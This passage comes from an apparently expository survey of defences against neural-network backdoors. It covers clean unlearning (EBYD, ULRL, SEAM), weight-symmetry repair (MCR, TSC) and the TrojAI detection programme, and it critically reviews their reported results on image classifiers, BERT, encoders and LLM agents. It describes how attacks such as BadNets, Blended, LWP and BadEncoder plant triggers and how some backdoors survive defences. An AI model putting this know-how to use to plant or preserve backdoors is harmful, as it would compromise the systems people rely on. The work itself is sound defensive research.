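CUL raises this model's exposure score from 0.09 to 0.91. The exposed model tends to put every picture in the aeroplane class, with or without a trigger, so EBYD takes the class this model predicts for clean pictures as the attacker's target. Neural Cleanse then needs to search for one class's trigger instead of ten. Its detection rate on this attack was 90% with the original model and 100% with the exposed one.

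This step assumes that a clean model would behave differently. But a model can easily misclassify most images by putting them all in one class, so a clean model might also do this after CUL. The published results do not show how often that happens.

To remove the backdoor, EBYD gives each neuron in the exposed model a mask value, initially 1, and adjusts the values to restore accuracy on the clean pictures:

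$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \sum_i \ell\big(f_{m \odot \theta_b}(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta_b$ denotes the exposed model's weights. Li and colleagues expect backdoor neurons to change most during this recovery, because the model has to repurpose them for the clean task. They delete neurons whose final mask values are below a threshold, usually between 0.4 and 0.7. This method, Recover-Pruning, reduced the BadNets model's ASR to 0.44%, with an ACC of 90.37%. Without the exposure step, the ASR after pruning was 30.70%.

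The exposed model can also help detect triggered inputs. Using it raised STRIP's AUC on BadNets from 66.47% to 98.16%, which suggests that the model still responds differently when the trigger is present. However, Li and colleagues say in one passage that high entropy indicates a triggered input, and in another that low entropy does. A defender without triggered samples would need to know which is correct. The initial 66.47% is also surprisingly low, since Gao and colleagues had found that STRIP made no errors on patch triggers in CIFAR-10.

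### Results on images

Exposure helped every removal method that Li and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. These are the averages over ten attacks:

| Removal method | ASR without exposure | ASR after CUL | ACC without exposure | ACC after CUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.29% | 6.88% | 92.20% | 89.69% |
| ANP | 9.61% | 2.73% | 91.92% | 90.91% |
| ABL | 37.57% | 10.68% | 86.04% | 90.81% |
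| Recover-Pruning | 7.53% | 1.37% | 91.04% | 91.40% |

ABL here means unlearning a trigger that Neural Cleanse has recovered. After CUL, it still failed on one attack, where ASR stayed at 94.57%, which is not apparent from the average. Neural Cleanse's detection rate ranged from 10% to 90% across the ten attacks without CUL and was 100% on all of them with it. STRIP's average AUC rose from 53.91% to 90.94%.

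On 20 classes of ImageNet, with a larger network and five attacks, EBYD reduced the average attack success rate from 91.89% to 10.08%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell from 78.98% to 75.09%. ANP, another defence, left the attack success rate at 24.63% and clean accuracy at 65.89%.

EBYD's lead over its rivals on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because the paper's tables give different results for those rivals. ANP leaves the Nash attack with a success rate of 13.28% in one table and 48.23% in another. EBYD's figures differ much less between the two tables.

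### Results on text

Li and colleagues ran six attacks on BERT classifiers for each of four text datasets. They compared EBYD with fine-tuning and with the word filter ONION. The averages were:

| Dataset | Classes | ASR: ONION | ASR: fine-tuning | ASR: EBYD | ACC: fine-tuning | ACC: EBYD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 41.35% | 43.12% | 24.09% | 86.69% | 88.67% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 40.13% | 23.12% | 21.93% | 87.57% | 90.94% |
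| Twitter (abusive posts) | 2 | 64.40% | 33.75% | 16.98% | 90.65% | 93.51% |
| AG's News (topics) | 4 | 45.51% | 22.94% | 18.67% | 89.69% | 91.09% |

EBYD had the lowest average ASR on every dataset, but its ASR was much higher than on CIFAR-10 images. Some of the remaining ASR is probably ordinary classification error. A film-review classifier with 89% accuracy misclassifies about one review in nine, and with only two classes, every mistake on a review outside the target class counts as a successful attack. That would explain roughly half of the 24.09% on SST-2, but much less of the ASR on AG's News, where mistakes can fall into several classes.

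The hardest attack to defend against was LWP, which poisons the weights of BERT's layers directly. EBYD left LWP with an attack success rate between 20% and 41%. On IMDB, plain fine-tuning beat EBYD on three of the six attacks.

CUL used the same objective for text and images, but with very different learning rates. The removal step had to change with the architecture. The mask covered neurons in the image networks, but in BERT it applied to the LayerNorm layers, which rescale each token's internal vector. Li and colleagues reported Neural Cleanse and STRIP results only for images, and neither method would run unchanged on sentences. EBYD as a whole is therefore a multi-domain defence. CUL alone is closer to format-agnostic, but it needs labelled samples and a classification model.

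The evidence that CUL exposes text backdoors is also weaker than it looks. On SST-2 and IMDB, accuracy fell sharply while ASR stayed about the same for four attacks. Both datasets have only two classes, so if unlearning makes the model misjudge a negative review, the model will call it positive. If the attacker's target is "positive" and accuracy on negative reviews falls to 20%, then 80% of negative reviews containing the trigger will count as successful attacks, even if the trigger has no effect.

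### ULRL: unlearning as a test of individual neurons

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) uses unlearning to find suspicious neurons. Its method, ULRL, records the weights of the final layer, then raises the loss on clean samples until accuracy falls below 20%. It flags neurons whose weights have changed abnormally and restores the original weights.

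Next, ULRL gives the flagged neurons $S$ new random weights and trains the whole model on the clean samples with an extra term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \alpha \sum_{k \in S} \frac{w_k \cdot w_k^{\text{ori}}}{\lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert w_k^{\text{ori}} \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between a neuron's current weights $w_k$ and its original ones $w_k^{\text{ori}}$. Minimising it pushes the suspicious neurons away from their original weights, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly.

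Min and colleagues illustrate this on a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger is a faint picture blended into the whole image. Two rounds of unlearning reduced test accuracy to 4.18%. The final layer has one neuron per class, and two of the ten exceeded the threshold of 3.5. Neuron 0, which belongs to the attacker's target class, scored 23.20, and neuron 6 scored 12.43. ULRL reset the 1,026 parameters of these two neurons. After eight rounds of retraining, ASR had fallen from 99.92% to 0.49%, and accuracy was 90.43%.

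The main experiments used 12 attacks, four image datasets and clean samples equal to 1% of each training set (500 pictures for CIFAR-10). Not every attack worked on every dataset, and only CIFAR-10 had all 12. ULRL reduced average ASR to between 0% and 2.54% on PreAct-ResNet18 networks. On VGG19-BN networks, average ASR was 12.66% on CIFAR-10 and 10.63% on road signs, where one attack kept an ASR of 40.20%. With only 50 or 100 clean pictures, ULRL failed to reduce ASR enough against several of the subtler attacks.

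On Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18, ULRL raised clean accuracy by an average of 4.57 points across nine backdoored models, but only because one model started at 2.04% and gained 54.53 points when retrained. Accuracy on the other eight fell by an average of 1.7 points.

Min and colleagues did not test text or audio. The calculation could run on the final layer of a text classifier, but in a sentiment model that layer has only two neurons, which is too few for an outlier test.

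They also tested RNP, the 2023 method that Li and colleagues extended into EBYD. RNP also unlearns clean samples and then prunes. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, it reduced average ASR to 6.60%, but accuracy fell by 9.61 points. This result comes from the developers of a competing method, but it suggests EBYD's small accuracy losses may be hard to reproduce.

### Whether unlearning really separates the two behaviours

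EBYD relies on the backdoor surviving clean unlearning, while ULRL relies on backdoor neurons changing more than the others. These assumptions seem opposed, but both can hold if unlearning strengthens the backdoor. Min and colleagues suggest that it does, because one way to make a model misclassify clean pictures is to strengthen the neurons that push inputs towards the attacker's class. If so, the backdoor survives because unlearning strengthens it, and the idea that clean behaviour and the backdoor depend on independent sets of weights is too simple.

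An earlier experiment, much like EBYD's confusion fine-tuning, had the opposite result. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 model for one round on 1,000 clean pictures, giving wrong labels to a growing share of them. As the share grew, both ACC and ASR fell almost to zero, and ASR fell slightly faster.

Their theoretical analysis helps to explain why. It treats the network as approximately linear in its weights near their starting values. Training on clean samples $C$ then changes the model's output on any other inputs $X$ by:

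$$\Delta(X) = \left\lVert \phi(X)\,\phi(C)^\top \big[\phi(C)\,\phi(C)^\top + \lambda I\big]^{-1} r \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ describes how the output for an input responds to each weight, $r$ is the gap between the new labels and the model's current outputs, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The product $\phi(X)\phi(C)^\top$ measures how much the two sets of inputs depend on the same weights. If it were zero for triggered inputs, unlearning the normal task could leave the backdoor intact. But a picture of a dog with a small sticker is still mostly a picture of a dog, so unlearning ordinary dogs will probably change the model's output on it too.

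Li and colleagues found that attack success rate outlasted clean accuracy under confusion fine-tuning, though the average exposure score of 0.76 was well below CUL's. The two teams used different networks and training settings. Zhu and colleagues also used only wrong labels, whereas Li and colleagues used random labels, which are sometimes right. Whether the backdoor survives therefore seems to depend on how the defender does the unlearning.

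A defender who only wants to remove the backdoor may not need it to survive unlearning. Zhu and colleagues' own defence, SEAM, makes the model forget both the normal task and the backdoor task, then retrains it on correctly labelled clean samples, which restore only the normal task. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the TrojanNet backdoor, SEAM reduced ASR from 100% to 3.17%, while ACC fell from 96.50% to 96.01%. It used about 50 images for forgetting and 5,000 for recovery. The same process may explain why plain fine-tuning works so much better after CUL, a question Li and colleagues left for further research. Good removal results are therefore weak evidence that unlearning isolated the backdoor.

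SEAM's results also contradict Li and colleagues' claim that no existing defence had been effective against both image and text backdoors. In 2022, Zhu and colleagues tested SEAM on two rounds of image models and three rounds of text models from the TrojAI programme, using clean samples equal to about 0.1% of the training data. They measured fidelity, which is ACC minus ASR after treatment, divided by the original ACC. A perfect score is 100%, and SEAM averaged 89–90% on the image rounds and 88–93% on the text rounds. In the two sentiment rounds, the attacker had trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed language model, which probably made those backdoors easier to remove. STRIP-ViTA had already covered images, text and audio in 2019, so EBYD was not the first defence to work on both formats, although it did combine exposure, detection and removal.

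### Evidence from newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to unlearn the backdoor rather than the clean behaviour. This also tests whether the two are separable, since removing an independent backdoor should do little harm to normal behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) supports this for CLIP-based models. When the defender knows the attack, the method removes the backdoor almost perfectly and keeps an average of 96% of clean accuracy. EBYD is for defenders who do not know the attack.

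For language models, *DUP* (2025) reverses EBYD's order. It first detects poisoned samples, then trains a copy of the model to produce outputs that differ from the original's on those samples. A second term in the loss trains the copy on correctly labelled clean samples to keep its accuracy from dropping. This term would be unnecessary if backdoor and clean behaviour were fully separate.

Two papers suggest that backdoors in large language models have more in common than their triggers would imply. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others, and proposes a kind of vaccination in which the defender plants a known backdoor and then unlearns it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar procedure in 115 experiments on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks. Planting the known backdoor erased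 about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed almost all of the rest. In models with up to four backdoors, further fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning one known backdoor still removed 52 of the 60 others.

These results are consistent with backdoors being partly separate from normal behaviour, but neither procedure unlearns clean behaviour. They also show that ordinary fine-tuning can destroy a backdoor in a language model, so a defender could not rely on a backdoor surviving while clean behaviour is unlearned. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* also warns that an attacker could design a backdoor that affects the model's internal activations differently from the backdoors defenders practise on. Unlearning the practice backdoors would then leave the attacker's in place.

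## Removing backdoors through the symmetry of a network's weights

Clean unlearning needs labelled samples, and the removal methods that follow it change with the architecture. Another group of removal methods treats a model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and looks for another point where the model is about as accurate but the backdoor no longer works. These methods don't search for a trigger or suspicious neurons. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) call an early method of this kind "data-format agnostic" and describe their own, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), as independent of the data format too.

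### Curves between trained networks

A network's loss on a given set of inputs depends on its weights, so one can picture the loss as a landscape over the space of weights. Training moves the weights downhill into a loss basin, a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss. Two networks of the same design that start from different random weights usually end up in different basins. The straight line between them often crosses a region of high loss, and a network halfway along it performs badly.

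In 2018 Garipov and colleagues showed that a curved path can avoid the high ground. Researchers call this property mode connectivity, a mode being one of the low-loss solutions. The backdoor defences use a simple kind of curve, the quadratic Bézier curve:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2 A + 2t(1-t)\,B + t^2 C, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The endpoints $A$ and $C$ are the fixed weights of two trained networks. The bend $B$ is a third full set of weights, which the defender trains. Each value of $t$ gives a complete network. At $t = 0.4$, for example, the weights are $0.36A + 0.48B + 0.16C$.

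To train the bend, the defender repeatedly picks a random $t$, computes the loss of the network $\gamma(t)$ on some clean samples, and adjusts $B$ to reduce it. With $L$ for the loss, this approximately solves:

$$\min_B \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,1)}\big[L(\gamma(t))\big]$$

$L$ can be whatever loss the model's original training used. The procedure therefore needs no formula for pixels, words or sound waves.

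### Mode connectivity repair

*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used such curves to remove backdoors, a method later papers call mode connectivity repair (MCR). Both endpoints can have the backdoor, because the defender trains the bend on clean samples only. That training rewards the networks along the curve for accuracy on clean inputs, but not for responding to the trigger.

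Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of backdoored networks on the same poisoned pictures, 10% of which had a patch in the bottom-right corner. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Every endpoint had an ASR of at least 98%. They then trained a curve between each pair with between 50 and 2,500 clean pictures, and took the network at $t = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10 and $t = 0.2$ for SVHN:

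| Data and number of clean pictures | MCR: ACC | MCR: ASR | Fine-tuning: ACC | Fine-tuning: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 77% | 3.3% | 74% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| SVHN, 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| SVHN, 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |
| SVHN, 50 | 82% | 16% | 76% | 60% |

On CIFAR-10, MCR and fine-tuning both removed the backdoor, but MCR kept more accuracy. On SVHN they were about equally accurate, but fine-tuning left much more of the backdoor. At $t = 0.1$, one backdoored network still has 81% of the weighting, so a fairly small move was enough. The direction of the move matters, though: when Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 weights instead, accuracy fell below 25% and the attack success rate stayed above 90%.

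Few defenders have two separately trained copies of the model they want to repair. For those with only one, Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy of it and using that as the second endpoint. They reported similar results for this version, but later tests by other groups were less favourable.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) ran MCR on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, using clean samples equal to 5% of the training set. MCR took longer to converge than the paper's own method and still left a higher ASR. The test first used the same backdoored model at both ends of the curve, and replacing one end with a fine-tuned copy did not help. The formula suggests why MCR did poorly with identical ends. If $C$ equals $A$, the curve folds into a straight line between $A$ and $B$, and the network at $t = 0.3$ is $0.58A + 0.42B$, a weighted average of the backdoored model and a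 retrained version of it.

Peng and colleagues ran MCR with a fine-tuned endpoint on 36 backdoored CIFAR10 models, covering 12 attacks at three poisoning rates each. ASR stayed above 15% on 30 of them. MCR did best when the attacker had poisoned many samples. Against BadNets, it left an ASR of 2.01% at a poisoning rate of 10%, but 18.06% at a rate of 1%. The result could also depend heavily on the network. Against LF, an attack that designs its trigger by frequency, MCR left an ASR of 97.32% on a PreAct-ResNet18, 22.22% on an Inception-v3 and 1.02% on a VGG19-BN, with the same data and poisoning rate.

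Peng and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned copy stays in the same basin as the original, where triggered inputs also have a low loss, so a curve that stays in that basin doesn't remove the backdoor. The second endpoint has to be in a different basin. Zhao and colleagues' separately trained networks were probably in different basins, which may be why MCR worked so well in their tests.

### Reordering neurons without changing the network

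A defender with one model can get an endpoint in a different basin by making use of a symmetry. The order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network computes exactly the same function. This property is called permutation invariance. In a simple network where layer $l$ has the weight matrix $W_l$, a reordering replaces it with

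$$W_l' = P_l\, W_l\, P_{l-1}^\top$$

where $P_l$ is a permutation matrix, which only changes the order of a list. The factor $P_l$ reorders the layer's own outputs, and $P_{l-1}^\top$ adjusts for the new order of its inputs. A layer of 64 neurons has about $10^{89}$ possible orders. Each is generally a different point in weight space, and all of them have the same loss on every input.

A network with two hidden neurons shows what this does to a curve. Write $\text{relu}(z)$ for $\max(0, z)$ and let the network compute:

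$$f(x) = 1 \cdot \text{relu}(1 \cdot x) + (-1)\cdot\text{relu}(-1 \cdot x) = x$$

The first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. The incoming and outgoing weights are both $(1, -1)$. Swapping the neurons changes both lists to $(-1, 1)$, and the network still computes $x$. But every weight averages to zero across the two versions, so a network halfway between them outputs 0 for every input.

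Now take the original weights as $A$ and the swapped ones as $C$. In this example $C = -A$, so the curve becomes:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-2t)\,A + 2t(1-t)\,B$$

At $t = 0.5$ the endpoints cancel out and the weights are $B/2$. The network at that point learned everything it can do from the clean samples used to train the bend.

Suppose all clean inputs are positive and all triggered inputs are negative. The second neuron is then a dormant backdoor neuron, which fine-tuning on clean inputs can't change. MCR has the same problem if its second endpoint is a fine-tuned copy. The dormant neuron is identical at both endpoints, so it is also the same at the bend, which normally starts halfway between them. Training the bend on clean inputs doesn't change the neuron, so the backdoor remains along the whole curve.

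With the swapped endpoint, the two endpoints cancel at $t = 0.5$, so the bend alone determines the middle network. One bend that works has weights of 2 into and out of the first neuron and 0 for the second. The middle network then computes $\text{relu}(x)$, which is correct on every clean input and 0 on every triggered one. A bend of $2A$ would restore the original network, including the backdoor, but would do no better on clean samples. At $t = 0.4$ the endpoints don't cancel completely. If the bend contributes nothing to the second neuron, that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights both shrink to a fifth of their original size, so its effect on the output is a twenty-fifth of what it was.

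In real networks, however, the weights of a reordered copy do not exactly cancel those of the original, and a backdoor may share neurons with normal behaviour. TSC also uses only reordering, which is one of several symmetries that *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes. In the example above, doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing one would also leave the function unchanged.

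### The two stages of TSC

In the first stage of TSC, the defender copies the backdoored model and reorders the copy's neurons so that they match the original's as badly as possible. Let $x_{i,l}$ be the list of outputs of layer $l$ on clean sample $i$. For each layer, the defender looks for the permutation:

$$P_l' = \arg\max_{P} \sum_i \lVert x_{i,l} - P\,x_{i,l} \rVert^2$$

Reordering a vector's entries does not change its length, so maximising this distance means pairing neurons that are active on different inputs. In the two-neuron example, the input 1 produces the hidden outputs $(1, 0)$. Keeping the order gives a squared distance of 0 and swapping gives 2, so TSC would swap. In a large layer, the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every order. Peng and colleagues apply it to the correlations between neurons.

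The defender then trains a curve from the original to the reordered copy and takes the network at $t = 0.4$. This network's loss on triggered inputs is much higher than the original's, but it also performs worse on the normal task.

The second stage restores accuracy. The defender reorders the new network's neurons again, this time to match the original's as closely as possible, then trains a second curve from the original to the reordered network and again keeps the network at $t = 0.4$. In the example Peng and colleagues plot, the loss on triggered inputs rises along the second curve, while the loss on clean inputs stays lower than it was after the first stage.

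One round is not enough to remove most backdoors, so the defender briefly fine-tunes the result and repeats both stages, for three rounds in all on a classifier. Adding rounds, or moving $t$ closer to 0.5, removes more of the backdoor but lowers ACC. Backdoors planted with fewer poisoned samples were harder to remove. At a poisoning rate of 10%, one or two rounds were enough for attacks such as BadNets, but at 1% it took three rounds to deal with every attack.

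TSC needs little data but a lot of training. Each curve takes 200 passes through the clean samples, so three rounds of two curves take 1,200. If the clean samples are 5% of the training set, this is about as much work as 60 passes through the whole set, compared with the 100 passes Peng and colleagues used to train their CIFAR10 models.

### What the theorem proves

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem that compares two curves starting from the same network $A$. One ends at $C$ and the other at $C'$. The theorem measures how far apart two networks are in layer $l$ on a dataset $D$ by comparing the layer's outputs:

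$$M_l(A, C; D) = \sum_i \lVert x_{i,l}^A - x_{i,l}^C \rVert^2$$

If $C'$ is at least as far from $A$ as $C$ is in every layer, then the average losses $\ell$ along the two curves have upper bounds $U$ and $U'$ such that:

$$\ell(A \to C) \le U, \qquad \ell(A \to C') \le U', \qquad U \le U'$$

The theorem also assumes that small changes in a layer's output cause limited changes in the loss, and that corresponding layers have weights of the same overall size, both between the two endpoints and between the two bends. Reordering guarantees matching sizes for the endpoints, but the bends come from training, so their matching sizes cannot be guaranteed in advance.

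Peng and colleagues conclude that reordering a copy of the backdoored model raises the upper bound on the loss for triggered inputs. That is correct under the assumptions, but a higher upper bound does not imply a higher loss, so the theorem leaves open whether TSC weakens the backdoor. For example, if $U = 1$ and $U' = 5$, the loss on triggered inputs could be 0.9 along the first curve and 0.1 along the second, and all three inequalities would still hold.

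The theorem also applies equally to clean and triggered inputs. An unaltered copy is at distance zero from the original on any dataset, so reordering it can only raise the upper bound. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound rises for clean inputs too, and give this as the reason for the second stage. The two kinds of input differ because training lowers the loss on clean samples and does nothing about triggered ones. Whether the loss on triggered inputs then rises is an empirical question. In the SSBA-backdoored model that Peng and colleagues plotted, this loss stayed low along MCR's curve and rose sharply along TSC's first curve.

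### Results on image classifiers

Peng and colleagues tested TSC on 86 image classifiers that they had tried to backdoor, of which 36 were trained on CIFAR10, 28 on road signs and 22 on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The defender had clean samples equal to 5% of the training set. They counted a defence as successful if ASR was below 15% afterwards, and TSC met this threshold on all 86. Five of the models had an ASR below 15% before any defence, so they provide little evidence that TSC works. The result also depends somewhat on the threshold, since nine of the repaired models ended with an ASR between 10% and 15%.

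The table gives averages for CIFAR10 and ImageNet100. It leaves out the road-sign models because the published figures for two rival defences, I-BAU and SAU, are identical to two decimal places on six of them, which looks like a copying error.

| Defence | CIFAR10: ACC | CIFAR10: ASR | ImageNet100: ACC | ImageNet100: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 89.0% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| MCR | 92.9% | 68.6% | 84.6% | 76.0% |
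| FT-SAM | 92.8% | 27.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| SAU | 90.1% | 5.4% | 74.3% | 4.4% |
| TSC | 90.6% | 5.2% | 78.8% | 3.4% |

TSC and SAU removed backdoors about equally well, but TSC kept more accuracy, especially on ImageNet100. SAU was also less consistent, as it missed the 15% line on six of these 58 models and one CIFAR10 model's ACC fell to 65.38%.

The Blended attack, which lays a faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole photograph, was among the hardest to remove. With 1% of the CIFAR10 training data poisoned, its attack success rate was 94.88%. TSC reduced this to 12.46%, while accuracy fell from 93.76% to 91.12%. MCR left the attack success rate at 93.10%, and the best of the other defences left it at 25.74%.

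The averages understate TSC's accuracy losses on ImageNet100 because they include six models, out of 22, whose ACC rose. Some attacks had lowered the model's ordinary accuracy, and retraining restored some of it. On the other 16 models, ACC fell by an average of 5.2 points. The largest drop was from 84.90% to 75.88%, for Blended at a poisoning rate of 1%. Applying TSC as a precaution to models with no backdoor also lowered ACC, by 2.0 points on a CIFAR10 model and 2.9 on an ImageNet100 model.

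The comparison with MCR is not quite even, because TSC trains six curves and MCR trains one. Peng and colleagues' ablation tests vary the number of rounds and the value of $t$, but none repeats the full procedure without the reordering. Their plots of individual curves provide some evidence that reordering matters, since ASR falls faster along TSC's first curve than along MCR's. TSC also kept ASR below 15% against attackers who knew how it worked, though Peng and colleagues designed those attacks themselves.

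A backdoor may return even after a defence has lowered the ASR. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) examined the networks on the straight line between repaired models and their backdoored originals. Several existing methods produced models that had a low ASR but were still close to the backdoored ones along this line, and these models were less robust when an attacker tried to retrain the backdoor. The paper predates TSC, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether further training brings a backdoor back after TSC.

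### Encoders trained without labels

Because TSC can use any loss, a defender can apply it directly to an encoder that has no classes. Peng and colleagues tested this on SimCLR, which trains an image encoder to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. The attack, BadEncoder, makes the encoder's output for a triggered picture resemble its output for pictures of a target class. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's outputs to measure ACC and ASR.

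They used two rounds of TSC with $t = 0.25$, and compared it with MCR and with SSL-Cleanse, a defence designed for self-supervised encoders. SSL-Cleanse recovers a trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does, and then makes the encoder unlearn it. These are averages over six combinations of encoder and task:

| Defence | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 99.2% |
| MCR | 73.6% | 18.4% |
| SSL-Cleanse | 71.9% | 3.9% |
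| TSC | 72.6% | 4.9% |

The specialised defence had a slightly lower ASR, and TSC had a slightly higher ACC, so TSC lost very little by being general in this comparison. MCR did better here than on classifiers. It removed the backdoor in four of the six combinations but failed in the two that involved house numbers.

Peng and colleagues also tried I-BAU and SAU, two defences for labelled data, on the encoder and linear classifier together. Both reduced ASR but badly damaged the encoders. On one task, ACC fell from 76.74% to 30.13% with I-BAU and 21.52% with SAU, but only to 71.11% with TSC. Continuing to train the encoder with its own method seems to preserve what it has learned.

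The CLIP experiment used much more data. CLIP's training set is not public, so Peng and colleagues substituted all of MS-COCO, which has about 120,000 pictures with five captions each. They backdoored the image encoder, then ran TSC with CLIP's usual training on pictures and captions. The table gives the results when CLIP classifies pictures without further training.

| Task | ACC before | ACC after TSC | ASR before | ASR after TSC |
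|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (objects and animals) | 94.06% | 90.25% | 99.86% | 0.88% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 67.72% | 61.69% | 99.96% | 0.28% |
| Pascal VOC 2007 (everyday scenes) | 71.22% | 75.08% | 99.92% | 1.45% |
| Road signs | 29.94% | 17.24% | 99.44% | 2.01% |
| CIFAR10 | 69.95% | 41.59% | 99.39% | 1.28% |

TSC removed the backdoor on every task, while MCR left ASR above 99% on all five. But TSC also reduced accuracy by 28 points on CIFAR10 and by more than a third on road signs. The paper reports these two tasks only in an appendix. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of what it knew about road signs and the small CIFAR10 pictures because MS-COCO resembles neither, though it does resemble Pascal VOC. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect when they repaired image classifiers with pictures from another source. If a carmaker repaired a general-purpose encoder this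 way, the encoder could lose much of its ability to recognise road signs.

### A general procedure with evidence from one format

TSC avoids most kinds of dependence on the input format. Moving it from pictures to recordings would not require writing a perturbation or a formula for the trigger, and would require labels only if the original training did. It can still depend on the format in two places.

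The first is the training procedure. TSC does not specify how to train the curves, so the defender has to know how the model was originally trained and be able to continue that training. This is easy for an ordinary classifier, but for SimCLR it means making altered copies of pictures, which is one of the steps that do not carry over to text. Peng and colleagues argue that public models usually come with a description of their training, and that a company attacked by one of its own staff would know the basic method. But a carmaker that bought its model might have to ask the contractor, who could be the attacker, how the model was trained.

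The reordering step depends on the architecture. In a convolutional network, the units to reorder are channels. If a network adds one layer's output to a later layer's, as a ResNet does, both layers need the same order. In a transformer, units cannot move freely from one attention head to another, because each head computes its own pattern of attention. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) describes a method called TransFusion, which aligns two transformers by alternating between reordering whole heads and reordering the units within each head. TSC would need a version of this procedure that can also make the match as bad as possible.

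By the definitions used here, TSC is format-agnostic only between models with the same kind of architecture. It should need no new code for a ResNet that classifies spectrograms, but it would for BERT, so overall it is a multi-domain defence. MCR fits the definition of format-agnostic better because mixing sets of weights works the same way in any network, but it is much less effective. TSC's advantage seems to come from its reordering step, which someone has to rewrite for each new kind of architecture.

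The larger gap is in the evidence, because Peng and colleagues repaired only image classifiers and image encoders, all of them convolutional networks. The appendices add road signs, two more kinds of network, clean models and attackers who know about the defence, but no other format. The only text was the captions in the CLIP experiment, and all the triggers were in the images. The experiments usefully show that TSC works with several ways of training an image model, but they don't show that it works on several formats.

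A defence that never refers to pixels can still rely on properties of image models. For example, TSC assumes that a backdoor will not come back while the defender trains a new bend on clean samples. This may be less true of a sentiment classifier with two classes, or of a language model whose backdoor is in weights that it also uses for ordinary words. Even among three image networks, MCR's ASR against LF ranged from 1% to 97%, while TSC's stayed between 1.31% and 3.78%. TSC's consistency is some reason to expect it to transfer, but the evidence comes from one attack on one image dataset.

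Neither MCR nor TSC appears to have been tested on text or audio in published work. Yu and colleagues compared seven defences on images, text and audio, but included neither. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (October 2026) compares its method for removing backdoors from language models with four others, none of which uses curves or reordering. Two are forms of fine-tuning, one trains consecutive layers to have similar activations, and one suppresses components that differ between clean and backdoored models.

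The most similar method for text is a simpler one from *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), which averages the weights of a backdoored model with those of several other models, for instance from public collections. The other models may have backdoors too, as long as the backdoors differ, because averaging should dilute each one. The defender needs no clean samples or training, but does need several models whose weights can be averaged. Averaging is most likely to work when all the models started from the same pre-trained model and stayed in the same basin, whereas TSC moves its copy out of the basin.

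## Detectors that read only the weights: the TrojAI programme

TSC repairs a model by changing its weights. A defender can also use the weights to judge whether a model has a backdoor, without running it on any input. Most of the evidence on how well this works across formats comes from the TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

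### How the programme tested detectors

TrojAI assumed that the defender, like the carmaker, has only the finished model. For each round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors. They released some with labels so that research teams could develop detectors. NIST kept the rest secret and ran the teams' detectors on them, using machines with no network connection, so nobody could work out by hand whether a test model had a backdoor. The secrecy mattered because in the February 2021 round, several of one team's early detectors did very well on the released models but poorly on the hidden ones.

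The test teams built 19,264 models in 27 datasets. They began with image classification and moved on to text (sentiment, names in a passage, question answering), object detection, reinforcement learning, malware in PDF files and Android apps, network traffic, and finally language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one reinforcement-learning round, an agent learned to cross a grid to a green square while avoiding lava. The trigger changed the numbers that described the agent's surroundings, which made a backdoored agent walk into the lava.

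Many of the backdoors were subtler than the one in BadNets. Some worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour, and a model could have up to four triggers. The test teams also tried to make every model accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples, because a detector might otherwise flag a model for performing badly. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme.

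At first, NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gave every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scored 0.69, and the target was half that. Teams soon learned to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. NIST later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

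### From weights to a score

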